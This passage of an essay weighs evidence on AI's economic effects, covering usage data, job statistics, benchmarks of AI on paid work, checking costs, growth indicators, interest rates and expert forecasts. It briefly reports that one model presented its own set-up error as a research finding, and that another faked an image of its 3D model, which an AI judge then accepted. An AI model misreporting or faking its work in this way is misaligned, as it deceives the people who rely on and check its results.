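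But counting conversations gives a quick question the same weight as a coding project that runs for hours. In the index's June report, Anthropic (2026) compared chat with Claude Code, a tool in which the AI carries out longer pieces of work by itself. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat but a single human instruction in Claude Code. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than chat on a five-point scale of how much people left to the AI's judgement. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating the same kinds of task more fully, and the rest from people using Claude Code for different work. As people move to such tools, the share of work they hand over can rise a great deal while the split between types of chat stays the same.

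The report also surveyed about 9,700 regular users, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, so the results reflect the views of enthusiastic users more than those of the workforce.

### Telling replacement from a downturn

Payroll data arrive within weeks and track pay and employment, which matter directly to people. They give good early warning of harm to particular groups but are a poor measure of machine output. Pay and employment can rise while machines take over tasks, as they did for weavers when spinning was mechanized. They can also fall because customers spend less, borrowing costs more, or firms hired too many people in the previous boom.

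Measuring the amount of work completed would help distinguish job losses caused by AI from those caused by a downturn. In an ordinary downturn, an insurer employs fewer claims clerks because it has fewer claims to handle. If AI replaces the clerks, the claims still get handled. The most useful comparison would therefore track both staff hours and completed work at similar firms that did and did not adopt AI.

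Suppose claims fall by 5% both at insurers that use AI and at insurers that don't. Clerks' hours fall by 20% at the insurers with AI and by 5% at those without it. The drop in claims explains 5 points of the 20-point fall, and the other 15 are an estimate of how much of the clerks' work AI replaced. If hours had fallen by 5% at both, there would be no sign of replacement, however many clerks had lost their jobs.

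Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not can show its effect on employment only if firms adopt it for reasons unrelated to their prospects. The study of telephone operators came close to meeting this condition. A software supplier that gave its customers an AI tool in random order would provide a similar test. Researchers would also need totals for the whole industry, because insurers that adopt AI might take customers from other insurers and so reduce employment at those firms too.

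The ADP data do not allow this comparison because the firms are anonymous. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead compared states, and found that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and fell least in states that use it little. This is consistent with AI replacing workers, but states that use a lot of AI also tend to have different industries.

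A stronger job market would be another, rougher test. In September 2026 the labour economist Guy Berger, in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, saw mounting evidence that the US labour market recovery had regained momentum. If firms start hiring young programmers and customer service staff again as business improves, the weak economy was probably the main reason they had stopped. If hiring recovers everywhere else while those occupations keep shrinking and their work still gets done, AI is the more likely cause.

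## Tests of AI systems on paid work

Payroll data and national accounts can show AI's effects only after firms start using it, which took decades with electricity and computers. To get earlier evidence, some researchers test AI systems on work that people have been paid to do, and ask people who know the trade to judge the results.

Three of these tests had very different results in 2026. The best AI systems matched or beat experienced professionals in about three quarters of comparisons on office tasks. They completed about a sixth of freelance projects to an acceptable standard. On tasks from one research organisation's work, they never met the standard it expects of its staff.

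### Office tasks, freelance projects and one employer's work

OpenAI designed *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to sample a wide range of computer work. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, OpenAI chose the occupations that earn the most in total and involve mainly computer work. Professionals from these occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and an expert's finished product, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck.

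Scores come from 220 of these tasks, which take an expert nearly seven hours on average. Another expert from the same occupation reads the request and ranks the competing submissions without being told who made which. Graders could sometimes guess, because Grok's answers occasionally mentioned its name. They agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so the scores partly reflect taste. In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with the human expert. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* notes that models beat the human baseline soon afterwards. In OpenAI's updated results, the best model won or tied about 74% of its comparisons.

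*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested entire projects instead. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 finished projects, including animated advertisements, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it.

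When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. These were cheaper than average, so they made up only 1.2% of the total value. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the rise is probably due to better conditions in the July round, when each model had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent to criticise its drafts. These scores predate models such as Claude Fable 5.2, which would probably do better.

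Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over tasks from his job to AI, which failed all of them. Epoch then gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from graphics to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored the results in October against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

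In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Again, no model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

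The choice of tasks makes the November result slightly understate what AI can do. Epoch had earlier dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If testers remove the tasks that machines have mastered, the remaining tasks will always be ones that machines fail.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch AI's staff work |
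|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Office tasks in 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects | 11 tasks in the October round |
| Question for the graders | Which product is better? | Would a reasonable client accept it? | Does it meet every requirement? |
| Human baseline | An expert's product | The freelancer's product | The standard for an employee |
| Best early result | 47.6% wins or ties (2025) | 2.5% of projects (October 2025) | 65% of requirements, no task passed (October 2026) |
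| Best later result | About 74% wins or ties | 15.8% of projects (July 2026) | 82% of requirements, no task passed (November 2026) |

### Why the scores differ

GPT-5 took both of the larger tests in 2025. It won 39% of its GDPval comparisons but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects.

The freelance test's stricter standard can hardly explain the large gap between the two tests. It is only somewhat stricter than asking whether work is usable, because it requires the AI's work to satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's did. Many of the GPT-5 products that lost to human work in OpenAI's test still seem to have been usable. When OpenAI asked more experts to rate a sample of them, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the rest described work that was usable or even better than the human version. If 71% of the 61% that lost were usable, then together with the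 39% that won, about 82% of GPT-5's products were good enough to use. This makes the gap even wider, at 82% against 1.7% in the freelance test.

The AI agents failed partly because many of the freelance projects involve video, animation or three-dimensional design, where agents have trouble checking whether the result looks right. In the first round, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' products and missing parts in 36%. One video ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The agents succeeded mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts, which are closer to what language models already did well.

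Projects also have many parts, and one bad part can make the whole project unacceptable. If an agent does each of a project's ten parts acceptably 90% of the time, and failures are independent, all ten will be acceptable only about 35% of the time. An agent can therefore have a high average score on single tasks but complete few projects acceptably.

The length of a project does not consistently predict how well AI models do on it. In GDPval, the models won less often on tasks that take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline in the freelance projects. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still cannot transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

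Both tests give the AI everything it needs to know, which employers rarely do. When OpenAI cut its requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job.

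Epoch's tasks require more of this missing work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models under test. Someone who knew the purpose of the experiment would have looked for a mistake in the set-up.

Epoch also requires the whole product to be good, so a model can meet an average of 82% of the requirements without completing any tasks. If a report needs ten things and contains eight, an employee still has to find out which two are missing and add them. Hong and colleagues point out that models may also be meeting the easier requirements first, in which case the remaining 18% would take more than 18% of the work.

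### When the machine is cheaper

In GDPval, an expert's time on one task cost $361 on average, valued at the median wage for each occupation. An attempt by GPT-5 cost less than $1, which is 474 times cheaper, ignoring differences in quality.

Quality does matter, so somebody has to check the attempt. Experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a product, which costs $86. Suppose that the expert checks the AI's attempt and does the task from scratch if it is not acceptable. The average cost is then

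cost with AI = price of the attempt + cost of checking + (1 − p) × cost of the expert's work

where p is the chance that the attempt is acceptable. If only a win counts as acceptable, p is 39% for GPT-5, and the cost is $1 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or $307. The saving is now 15%.

With these numbers, using the machine saves money only if p is above 24%, because the expected saving of p × $361 must exceed the $87 spent on the attempt and the check. OpenAI's older model GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, so using it would have raised the cost. The table shows how the result changes with the chance of success and the cost of checking.

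| Chance that the attempt is acceptable | Cost if checking takes $86 | Cost if checking takes $43 | Cost of the expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | $403 | $360 | $361 |
| 39% | $307 | $264 | $361 |
| 74% | $181 | $138 | $361 |
| 95% | $105 | $62 | $361 |
| 100% | $87 | $44 | $361 |

The price of the attempt hardly affects these results. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest setting, costs $7.09 per task on a separate set of coding tasks. At that price, the break-even chance in the example would rise only from 24% to 26%. Checking has a much larger effect, because even a machine that never failed would still cost about a quarter as much as the expert if someone spent 109 minutes checking each product.

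These figures are unfavourable to the machine in some ways. If usable work is enough, p rises from 39% to 82% and the cost falls to $152. Many employers also review their own staff's work, and if the expert's work needed the same $86 check, the break-even chance would fall from 24% to about 19%. An expert who finds a fault in the machine's work can often repair it without starting again.

The comparison favours the machine in other ways, because it assumes the check catches every serious mistake. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic errors. Experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. If 61% of attempts fail, about 1.8% of all attempts are catastrophic. Using the work unchecked saves $360 each time, so the savings would disappear if each catastrophe cost about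 $20,000, even if the other failures did no harm.

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to check projects and adjusted it until it matched people's decisions on work by older AI models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%, so at least 65% of the work it approved was unacceptable. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model. A judge would have had to open the 3D model to notice, and AI agents are still bad at operating 3D software.

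For long projects, the attempt itself can be expensive. The spending limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for Opus 4.8. At the average price of $633, Fable 5's 15.8% chance of success is worth $100, and Opus 4.8's 8.3% chance is worth $53. An attempt that used Fable 5's full budget would lose money on average, even if checking were free. Many attempts presumably cost less than the limit, and a client could choose only the kinds of project that AI does well. Mazeika and colleagues also calculate how much the total cost of all 240 projects would fall if clients used the cheapest acceptable method for each one. They leave out the cost of failed attempts and checking, so their measure is an upper limit on the savings.

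A break-even point also means that steady technical progress can produce sudden changes in use. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found that AI improves gradually across many tasks at once and rarely jumps ahead on a few. They used over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks. But an employer who saves nothing by using AI at a 20% success rate, and a lot at 60%, may go from handing over none of a task to handing over all of it.

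### From doing a task to producing the output

A perfect score on GDPval would be evidence about only part of the economy's work. Workers in its 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of what US employers pay all their employees. Up to 40% of an included occupation's tasks can be done away from a computer, and GDPval doesn't test those tasks. If that share were 40% in every occupation and pay were spread evenly over tasks, the kind of work GDPval tests would account for about 11% of employees' pay.

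Within an occupation, the sample depends on what the experts consider typical. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* gives the example of recreation workers. A summer camp director may think mainly of organising activities and equipment, while someone at a city community centre may spend far more time on schedules and paperwork.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of GDP. They argue that AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields and that many ordinary tasks can't justify the price of a top model. Their own test covers areas such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and omits government and real estate. That selection is sensible for following the best models, but a test of whether machines out-produce people has to include ordinary work.

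Much paid work is physical or involves other people. GDPval omits manual labour, conversations with colleagues, and tasks that need confidential data or a company's own software. The Remote Labor Index omits tutoring, project management and other work that requires dealing with the client or a team. In November 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick judged Claude Fable 5.2 to be almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. But he notes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that most jobs involve many tasks besides using a computer.

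Some work is missing from the lists researchers use to choose test tasks. GDPval relies on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which many studies of exposure to AI also use. Stanford researchers interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O*NET, about 13 per occupation (Nordqvist, 2026, *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*). The count doesn't show how much time these tasks take, so the untested share of a job remains unknown.

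Employers also pay people to be responsible for the result. A client can come back a year later and ask an accountant to explain a figure, and the accountant can lose a licence for signing false accounts. None of the three tests measures this, because the work ends when the grader has seen it. An AI company could take on some of the responsibility by insuring its customers against mistakes, but any comparison with wages should then include the cost of the insurance.

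The untested part of a job can matter more than its share of the hours suggests. Suppose AI takes over 80% of an employee's hours, and checking its work takes no time. The employee can then handle five times as much work, so a firm with a fixed amount of work needs only a fifth of the staff. But if the remaining 20% is essential, such as finding out what a customer wants, output still falls to zero when the last employee leaves. AI could get near-perfect test scores both in this firm and in one that needs no people.

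A fixed set of tasks will also become outdated as people move into new kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this may matter less with AI than it did with earlier machines, because a system able to do all of today's remote work would probably have the general skills to take over new jobs. The best score on the index was still 15.8% in July 2026, which is too low to test that argument.

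## Indicator sets, interest rates and expert forecasts

No single measure is reliable enough yet to show that AI is transforming the economy, so some economists check whether several measures are all moving as growth models predict. Others study what people expect, using the interest rates investors accept or forecasts from experts.

### Nordhaus's six tests

In Nordhaus's model, growth explodes when machines can replace labour easily enough. Nordhaus also asked how ordinary statistics would change as such an explosion approached. The January 2017 version of his paper applies six tests to US data, most of which end in about 2014.

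| Sign of approaching explosive growth | What the US data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one | Close to one, and possibly on either side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
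| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information technology is a growing part of all capital | Growing, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Productivity is speeding up in industries that use information technology | No broad increase | Negative |

The last test is for gains that statisticians have missed. If computers were improving much faster than official figures recorded, the firms using them would seem to get more and more output from the same inputs.

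Nordhaus estimated how long the trends in the two positive tests would take to reach a singularity, defined as growth above 20% a year. In his simulation, growth passes that rate when capital receives about 80% of income. Rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, the US capital share would reach that level in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Information technology would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock.

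Repeating the first calculation with current data gives almost the same date, despite a decade of progress in AI. The non-labour share of income in the US nonfarm business sector was 47.3% in the third quarter of 2026. If that share rose by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would take another 70 years to reach 80%, in 2096.

Nordhaus reached the same conclusion in the version he published in a journal in 2021. In its introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints, he tentatively concludes that the singularity is not near and offers the tests as an early warning.

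It is unclear how early the warning would come. The extrapolation assumes that machines will keep improving and replacing labour at the pace of the early 2000s, but advanced AI is expected to change that pace. The capital share also might not rise, since it stays at about 37% in one of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios even as growth accelerates. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* also objected that Nordhaus relies on a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with strong built-in assumptions about technology.

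Tom Davidson replied to Nordhaus in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He accepted the missing signs as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would come within a couple of decades, but thought they were little evidence of what would happen after that. He also suggested that the rapid growth of machine learning might itself be an early sign. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate that AI GDP grew by 145% in 2025 fits that suggestion, although much of the growth came from companies buying chips ahead of demand.

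Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He multiplied a chance of over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of over a third that it then leads to growth of 30% a year. The tests mostly provide evidence about when such AI will arrive, and they can provide little evidence about whether it would lead to that growth until AI can do far more of the economy's work.

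### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

Nordhaus hoped that his tests would become a running scoreboard, and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab now maintains something close to one. The Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows 12 US indicators, updated monthly, to detect a change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. The tracker was first called the Takeoff Tracker and is now called the Transformation Tracker.

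| Indicator | Evidence of transformation, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Growth of output | Neutral |
| Growth of total factor productivity | Neutral |
| Growth of labour productivity | Neutral |
| Growth of energy consumption | Neutral |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any industry | Neutral |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild |
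| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research assets | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's May readings, published in a June research note, rated seven indicators neutral and three mild. The Lab concluded that there was no decisive evidence of transformation. Only the real interest rate had changed category. The Lab still described rates as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range, so the indicator had probably just crossed a threshold.

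Each rating compares an indicator with its own behaviour before the pandemic:

1. The Lab fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measures how far the indicator normally strays from the trend and for how long.
2. It takes the trend's value in 2010 and simulates many possible later paths around that value, as if the trend had gone flat.
3. It compares the indicator's average over the latest year with those simulated paths. A value higher than 80% of them counts as mild evidence, and one higher than 95% of them as strong evidence. A value in the lowest 20% counts as evidence against transformation.

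Averaging over a year stops one unusual quarter from changing a rating. For instance, the third quarter of 2026, when labour productivity rose 4.9%, is only one of the four quarters in the latest yearly average.

Using a flat line after 2010 can make the continuation of an old trend count as strong evidence. For example, suppose a share has risen by 0.2 percentage points every year since the 1990s and stood at 34% in 2010. If it normally strays from its trend by about one point, a value above roughly 35.6% counts as strong evidence. The share would reach 36% in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, just by following its old trend.

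The two measures rated "strong" are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. The Lab itself describes both as continuing their historical upward trends. It chose the flat line deliberately, because it considers the persistence of such a trend to be evidence too. That is reasonable if the question is whether the economy is moving towards one run by machines, but a strong rating doesn't show that anything changed when modern AI arrived.

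The total is also hard to interpret because the indicators are far from independent. If they were independent and nothing had changed since 2010, about 2.4 of the 12 would reach mild or strong by chance, and just as many would count against transformation. In July, six reached mild or strong and none counted against transformation, which is more than chance would usually produce. But three of those six measure the growing share of software, research or computers in what businesses own.

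The Lab kept three of Nordhaus's six signs: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information technology in capital. It left out the elasticity of substitution and unrecorded productivity gains because timely estimates are hard to get. It also left out the ratio of capital to output because explosive growth could raise or lower it. Early on, companies may build data centres well before the centres produce much, which would raise the ratio. Once machines can run production without waiting for people, each machine should produce more and more, which would lower it.

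Nordhaus's own model has the same ambiguity. The ratio of capital to output rises if a machine that is twice as good counts as two machines, but falls if it counts as one, because output per machine keeps rising. The slow decline in this ratio, which Nordhaus recorded as a negative result, is therefore weaker evidence against a singularity than it appeared.

### Following a dollar down the supply chain

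The two network-adjusted capital shares are the tracker's most original measures. An ordinary capital share covers only the firm that sells the product. The network-adjusted version also tracks the money that the firm pays its suppliers, and the money they pay theirs.

Suppose a company sells a phone for $100. It pays $30 to its workers, keeps $30 for its owners and spends $40 on chips. The chip maker pays $10 of that to its workers, keeps $20 for its owners and spends $10 on silicon. The silicon producer divides its $10 equally between workers and owners. Owners along the chain receive $30 + $20 + $5 = $55 of the $100 sale, so the network-adjusted capital share is 55%. The phone company's own capital share is 50%, since its owners receive $30 of its $60 in value added.

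The measure can also be applied to an industry that buys from itself. A robot industry might pay 10% of its revenue to workers and 40% to owners, and spend the other half on robots. The half spent on robots returns to the industry as revenue and is split the same way again, so workers eventually receive 10% ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 20%, and owners 80%. If the industry stopped needing workers, the owners' share would rise to 100%. Machines would then be making more machines without paid human work at any stage, which many models of explosive growth require.

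No American industry is visibly moving in that direction. The Lab reports that the share for electronics is flat or slightly falling, and that the highest share in any industry is below a peak reached earlier this century.

Like the ordinary capital share, this measure tracks payments, so market power could raise it without any automation. Even a share of 99% would not show that an industry was close to Cotra's threshold of adequacy, because production might stop without the work that the remaining 1% pays for.

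### Interest rates as a forecast

Most of the tracker's indicators describe the present, but interest rates also depend on what people expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish have argued that if investors expected AI to bring either explosive growth or human extinction, long-term real interest rates would be high. (A real rate is the interest left after inflation.)

Someone who expects to be ten times richer in a decade has little reason to save, since an extra dollar will matter much less then than it does now. Such a person would rather borrow and spend some of the future wealth today. If most people felt this way, there would be many borrowers and few lenders, and interest rates would have to rise until enough people were willing to lend. People who expect to be dead in a decade also have little reason to save, so they too push rates up. A common textbook formula combines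 the two effects:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of catastrophe + aversion to uneven spending × growth of consumption

Impatience is how much people prefer having something now to having it next year. The aversion term measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If that term equals one, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much.

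Stanford's Lab points out a second way that advanced AI can raise interest rates. Machines that can replace workers make additional capital more productive, so firms are willing to pay more to borrow money for it.

The table shows how much interest rates should move through the first channel alone, assuming impatience of 1% a year and an aversion of one. In the explosive case, growth is 2% a year for five years and 20% a year for the next five.

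| What savers expect over the next ten years | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Growth of 2% a year | 3.0% |
| A 10% chance of the explosive case | 3.6% |
| A 50% chance of the explosive case | 6.5% |
| Certainty of the explosive case | 12.0% |
| Growth of 2% a year, with a 10% chance of extinction within ten years | 4.1% |

If investors confidently expected explosive growth, the rise in interest rates would be unmistakable. A one-in-ten chance would add only 0.6 percentage points, which would be easy to miss because ordinary economic news often moves rates by that much. The same chance of extinction would raise rates more, since people who expect to be rich still have some reason to save, while savings are worthless to people who die. High rates therefore couldn't show which outcome investors expected. If explosive growth is more than ten years away, the ten-year rate might not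 move at all, so rates on longer-term bonds are a better guide.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared countries' real interest rates with growth forecasts and found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term rates. Evidence about catastrophe is thinner and mostly dates from the Cold War. Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod found that Americans who considered nuclear war less likely saved more. Both results support the direction of the argument, but the first is based on growth differences of a few percentage points, and the second concerns nuclear war rather than AI.

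Stanford's Lab uses the yield on ten-year US government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. The Lab rated this measure mild in July 2026, meaning that real rates were higher than its flat benchmark would usually produce, but they were still far below the 12% in the table. The same kind of bond yielded about 4% in early 2000, when few people expected machines to take over production within a decade.

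Interest rates can rise for reasons largely unrelated to expectations about AI, such as heavy government borrowing. In the AI boom, companies are also borrowing large sums for data centres, which raises rates directly, whether or not the investment pays off.

Interest rates could also stay low even if people expected a transformation. The formula assumes that everyone shares in the growth, but a worker who expects AI to destroy the value of their labour has good reason to save more while they still earn a wage. If most households thought this way, their extra saving would lower interest rates. The formula works best for people who expect to own a good part of what the machines produce.

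A minority of investors with correct beliefs might also have little effect on market prices, because those beliefs are hard to trade on. An investor who is sure that growth will explode in eight years may have to endure seven years of losses first. Someone who expects extinction can profit only by borrowing now and spending the money beforehand, and few people can borrow much for that purpose at the rates governments pay.

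Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Under the textbook formula, that would mean the releases led investors to expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. The fall might also reflect the worker's motive for saving. A couple of years of releases is a small sample, but it doesn't support the idea that each advance made investors think an explosion was more likely.

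Moderate interest rates are good evidence that investors as a group are not confident of explosive growth within about ten years. They are much weaker evidence about what AI will be able to do, because investors may expect very capable AI and still doubt that it will raise growth much. Most economists who have given detailed forecasts hold roughly this view.

### What economists and forecasters expect

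Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), including Halperin, collected these forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions, and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average. The researchers paid the experts and superforecasters by the hour and the public a flat fee.

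Participants first gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, years of research are done in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not employers have adopted it.

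On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% probability, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The groups then forecast how they expected the US economy to develop, and how it would develop under each of the three scenarios. The table gives the median mid-century forecasts for their own expectations and for the rapid scenario.

| | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Yearly GDP growth, 2045–49 | The same, if progress is rapid | Labour force participation, 2050 | The same, if progress is rapid |
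|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Growth averaged about 2.4% a year in 2021–25, so even the economists' rapid case, 3.5%, adds only about one percentage point. Compounded, that would make the economy of 2050 about 25% larger than they otherwise expect. Growth of 3.5% is below the 4.1% that the United States averaged between 1951 and 1973. No group's median forecast was near the 20% or 30% that people usually mean by explosive growth.

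Participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025. Part of the expected fall comes from an ageing population. To isolate AI's effect, Karger and colleagues compared the rapid case with the slow one, in which economists expect participation of 59.2% in 2050. The 4.2-point difference is equivalent to about 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million. They add that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways too, so the gap is not purely an effect of AI.

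The forecasts for labour's share of income bear most directly on whether machines out-produce people by the income measure. Economists expect the share to fall from 55.5% in 2025 to 50% in 2050, or to 45% if AI progress is rapid. AI experts expect 40% in the rapid case. The economists expect the economy to grow by only 3.5% a year in that case, so in their forecast, as in Nordhaus's simulation, labour's share falls below half without explosive growth.

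*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, describes the economists' written explanations for expecting so little growth from such capable machines. Many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others expected shortages of energy and chips, or thought that an ageing population, less immigration and trade wars would cancel some of the gains. Several noted that no developed economy has sustained growth above 10%.

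Slow adoption is a good argument about 2030, when the rapid scenario would have just arrived. It is weaker for 2050, when firms would have had 20 years to hire machines that do most work as cheaply as people. The appeal to precedent is weaker still, because Davidson notes that world growth rates of 0.3% a year in 1400 and 3% in 1900 were both faster than anything seen before them. Growth would stay at 3.5% only if some essential work remained scarce for decades, as in the weak-links models. That could happen, especially if people insist on human carers or governments restrict the machines, but the scenario removes many of the usual reasons for such scarcity.

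The economists were much less sure about the rapid case than the medians suggest. They typically gave an 80% chance that growth in 2045–49 would be between 1% and 7%. Their combined forecasts give about a one-in-seven chance that participation falls below 45%.

The sample is a more practical weakness, since only about 3% of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. The institute's summary calls the 69 participants "leading economists", but only two came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel prize winners, that the researchers had tried to recruit. Participants were younger, less cited and more often European than the economists invited. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference to the main results, but people willing to spend eight hours on the subject may hold unusual views about it, which this weighting can't correct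 for.

Depending on the question, 11% to 21% of the economists also gave inconsistent answers, with ranges and probabilities that Karger and colleagues could not reconcile when they fitted probability curves to them. Thinking about an unfamiliar world under several conditions is hard, and some people probably raised their usual growth forecast a little without working through what the scenario implied.

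### Disagreement about AI or about economics

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists forecasts of extra growth from AI that range from Acemoglu's 0.07% a year to 30% a year in a model from Epoch AI. Ege Erdil, who led the work on that model, did not personally expect such growth in the United States within ten years. The highest forecasts assume that AI can do nearly everything, and the lowest assume that it affects about 5% of tasks. Cunningham concluded from this kind of comparison that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

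Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from their survey. Their method separates uncertainty about which scenario will happen from uncertainty about the economy within each scenario. The first part can be calculated roughly as

variance between scenarios = p × (1 − p) × (difference in expected growth)²

where p is the chance of rapid progress. For 2025–29 the economists put p at 14% and expect growth of 3.3% if progress is rapid. Since they expect 2.5% overall, they must expect about 2.4% otherwise. The variance between scenarios is then 0.14 × 0.86 × 0.93², or about 0.10. The total is about 2.2, judging by the spread of the combined forecasts, so the scenarios account for only about 5% of it. That is close to the 5.2% in a summary of the survey quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

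The other 95% includes more than disagreement about the economics of AI. Part of it is each forecaster's own uncertainty about recessions, wars and immigration, which would exist without AI. The scenarios also stop in 2030, so in the mid-century forecasts the method counts disagreement about later AI progress as disagreement about economics. The three categories are broad, and "rapid" includes both machines that narrowly surpass people at most tasks and machines that far surpass them at everything.

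In the survey, economists told to assume very capable AI changed their growth forecasts by only about a percentage point. Some economists who build models of AI would change theirs far more. In a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. In Charles Jones's newer weak-links model, replacing all cognitive labour raises output by only 19% in total, equivalent to about 15 months of growth at that rate. The smaller gain comes from the more capable AI, so these economists plainly disagree about economics.

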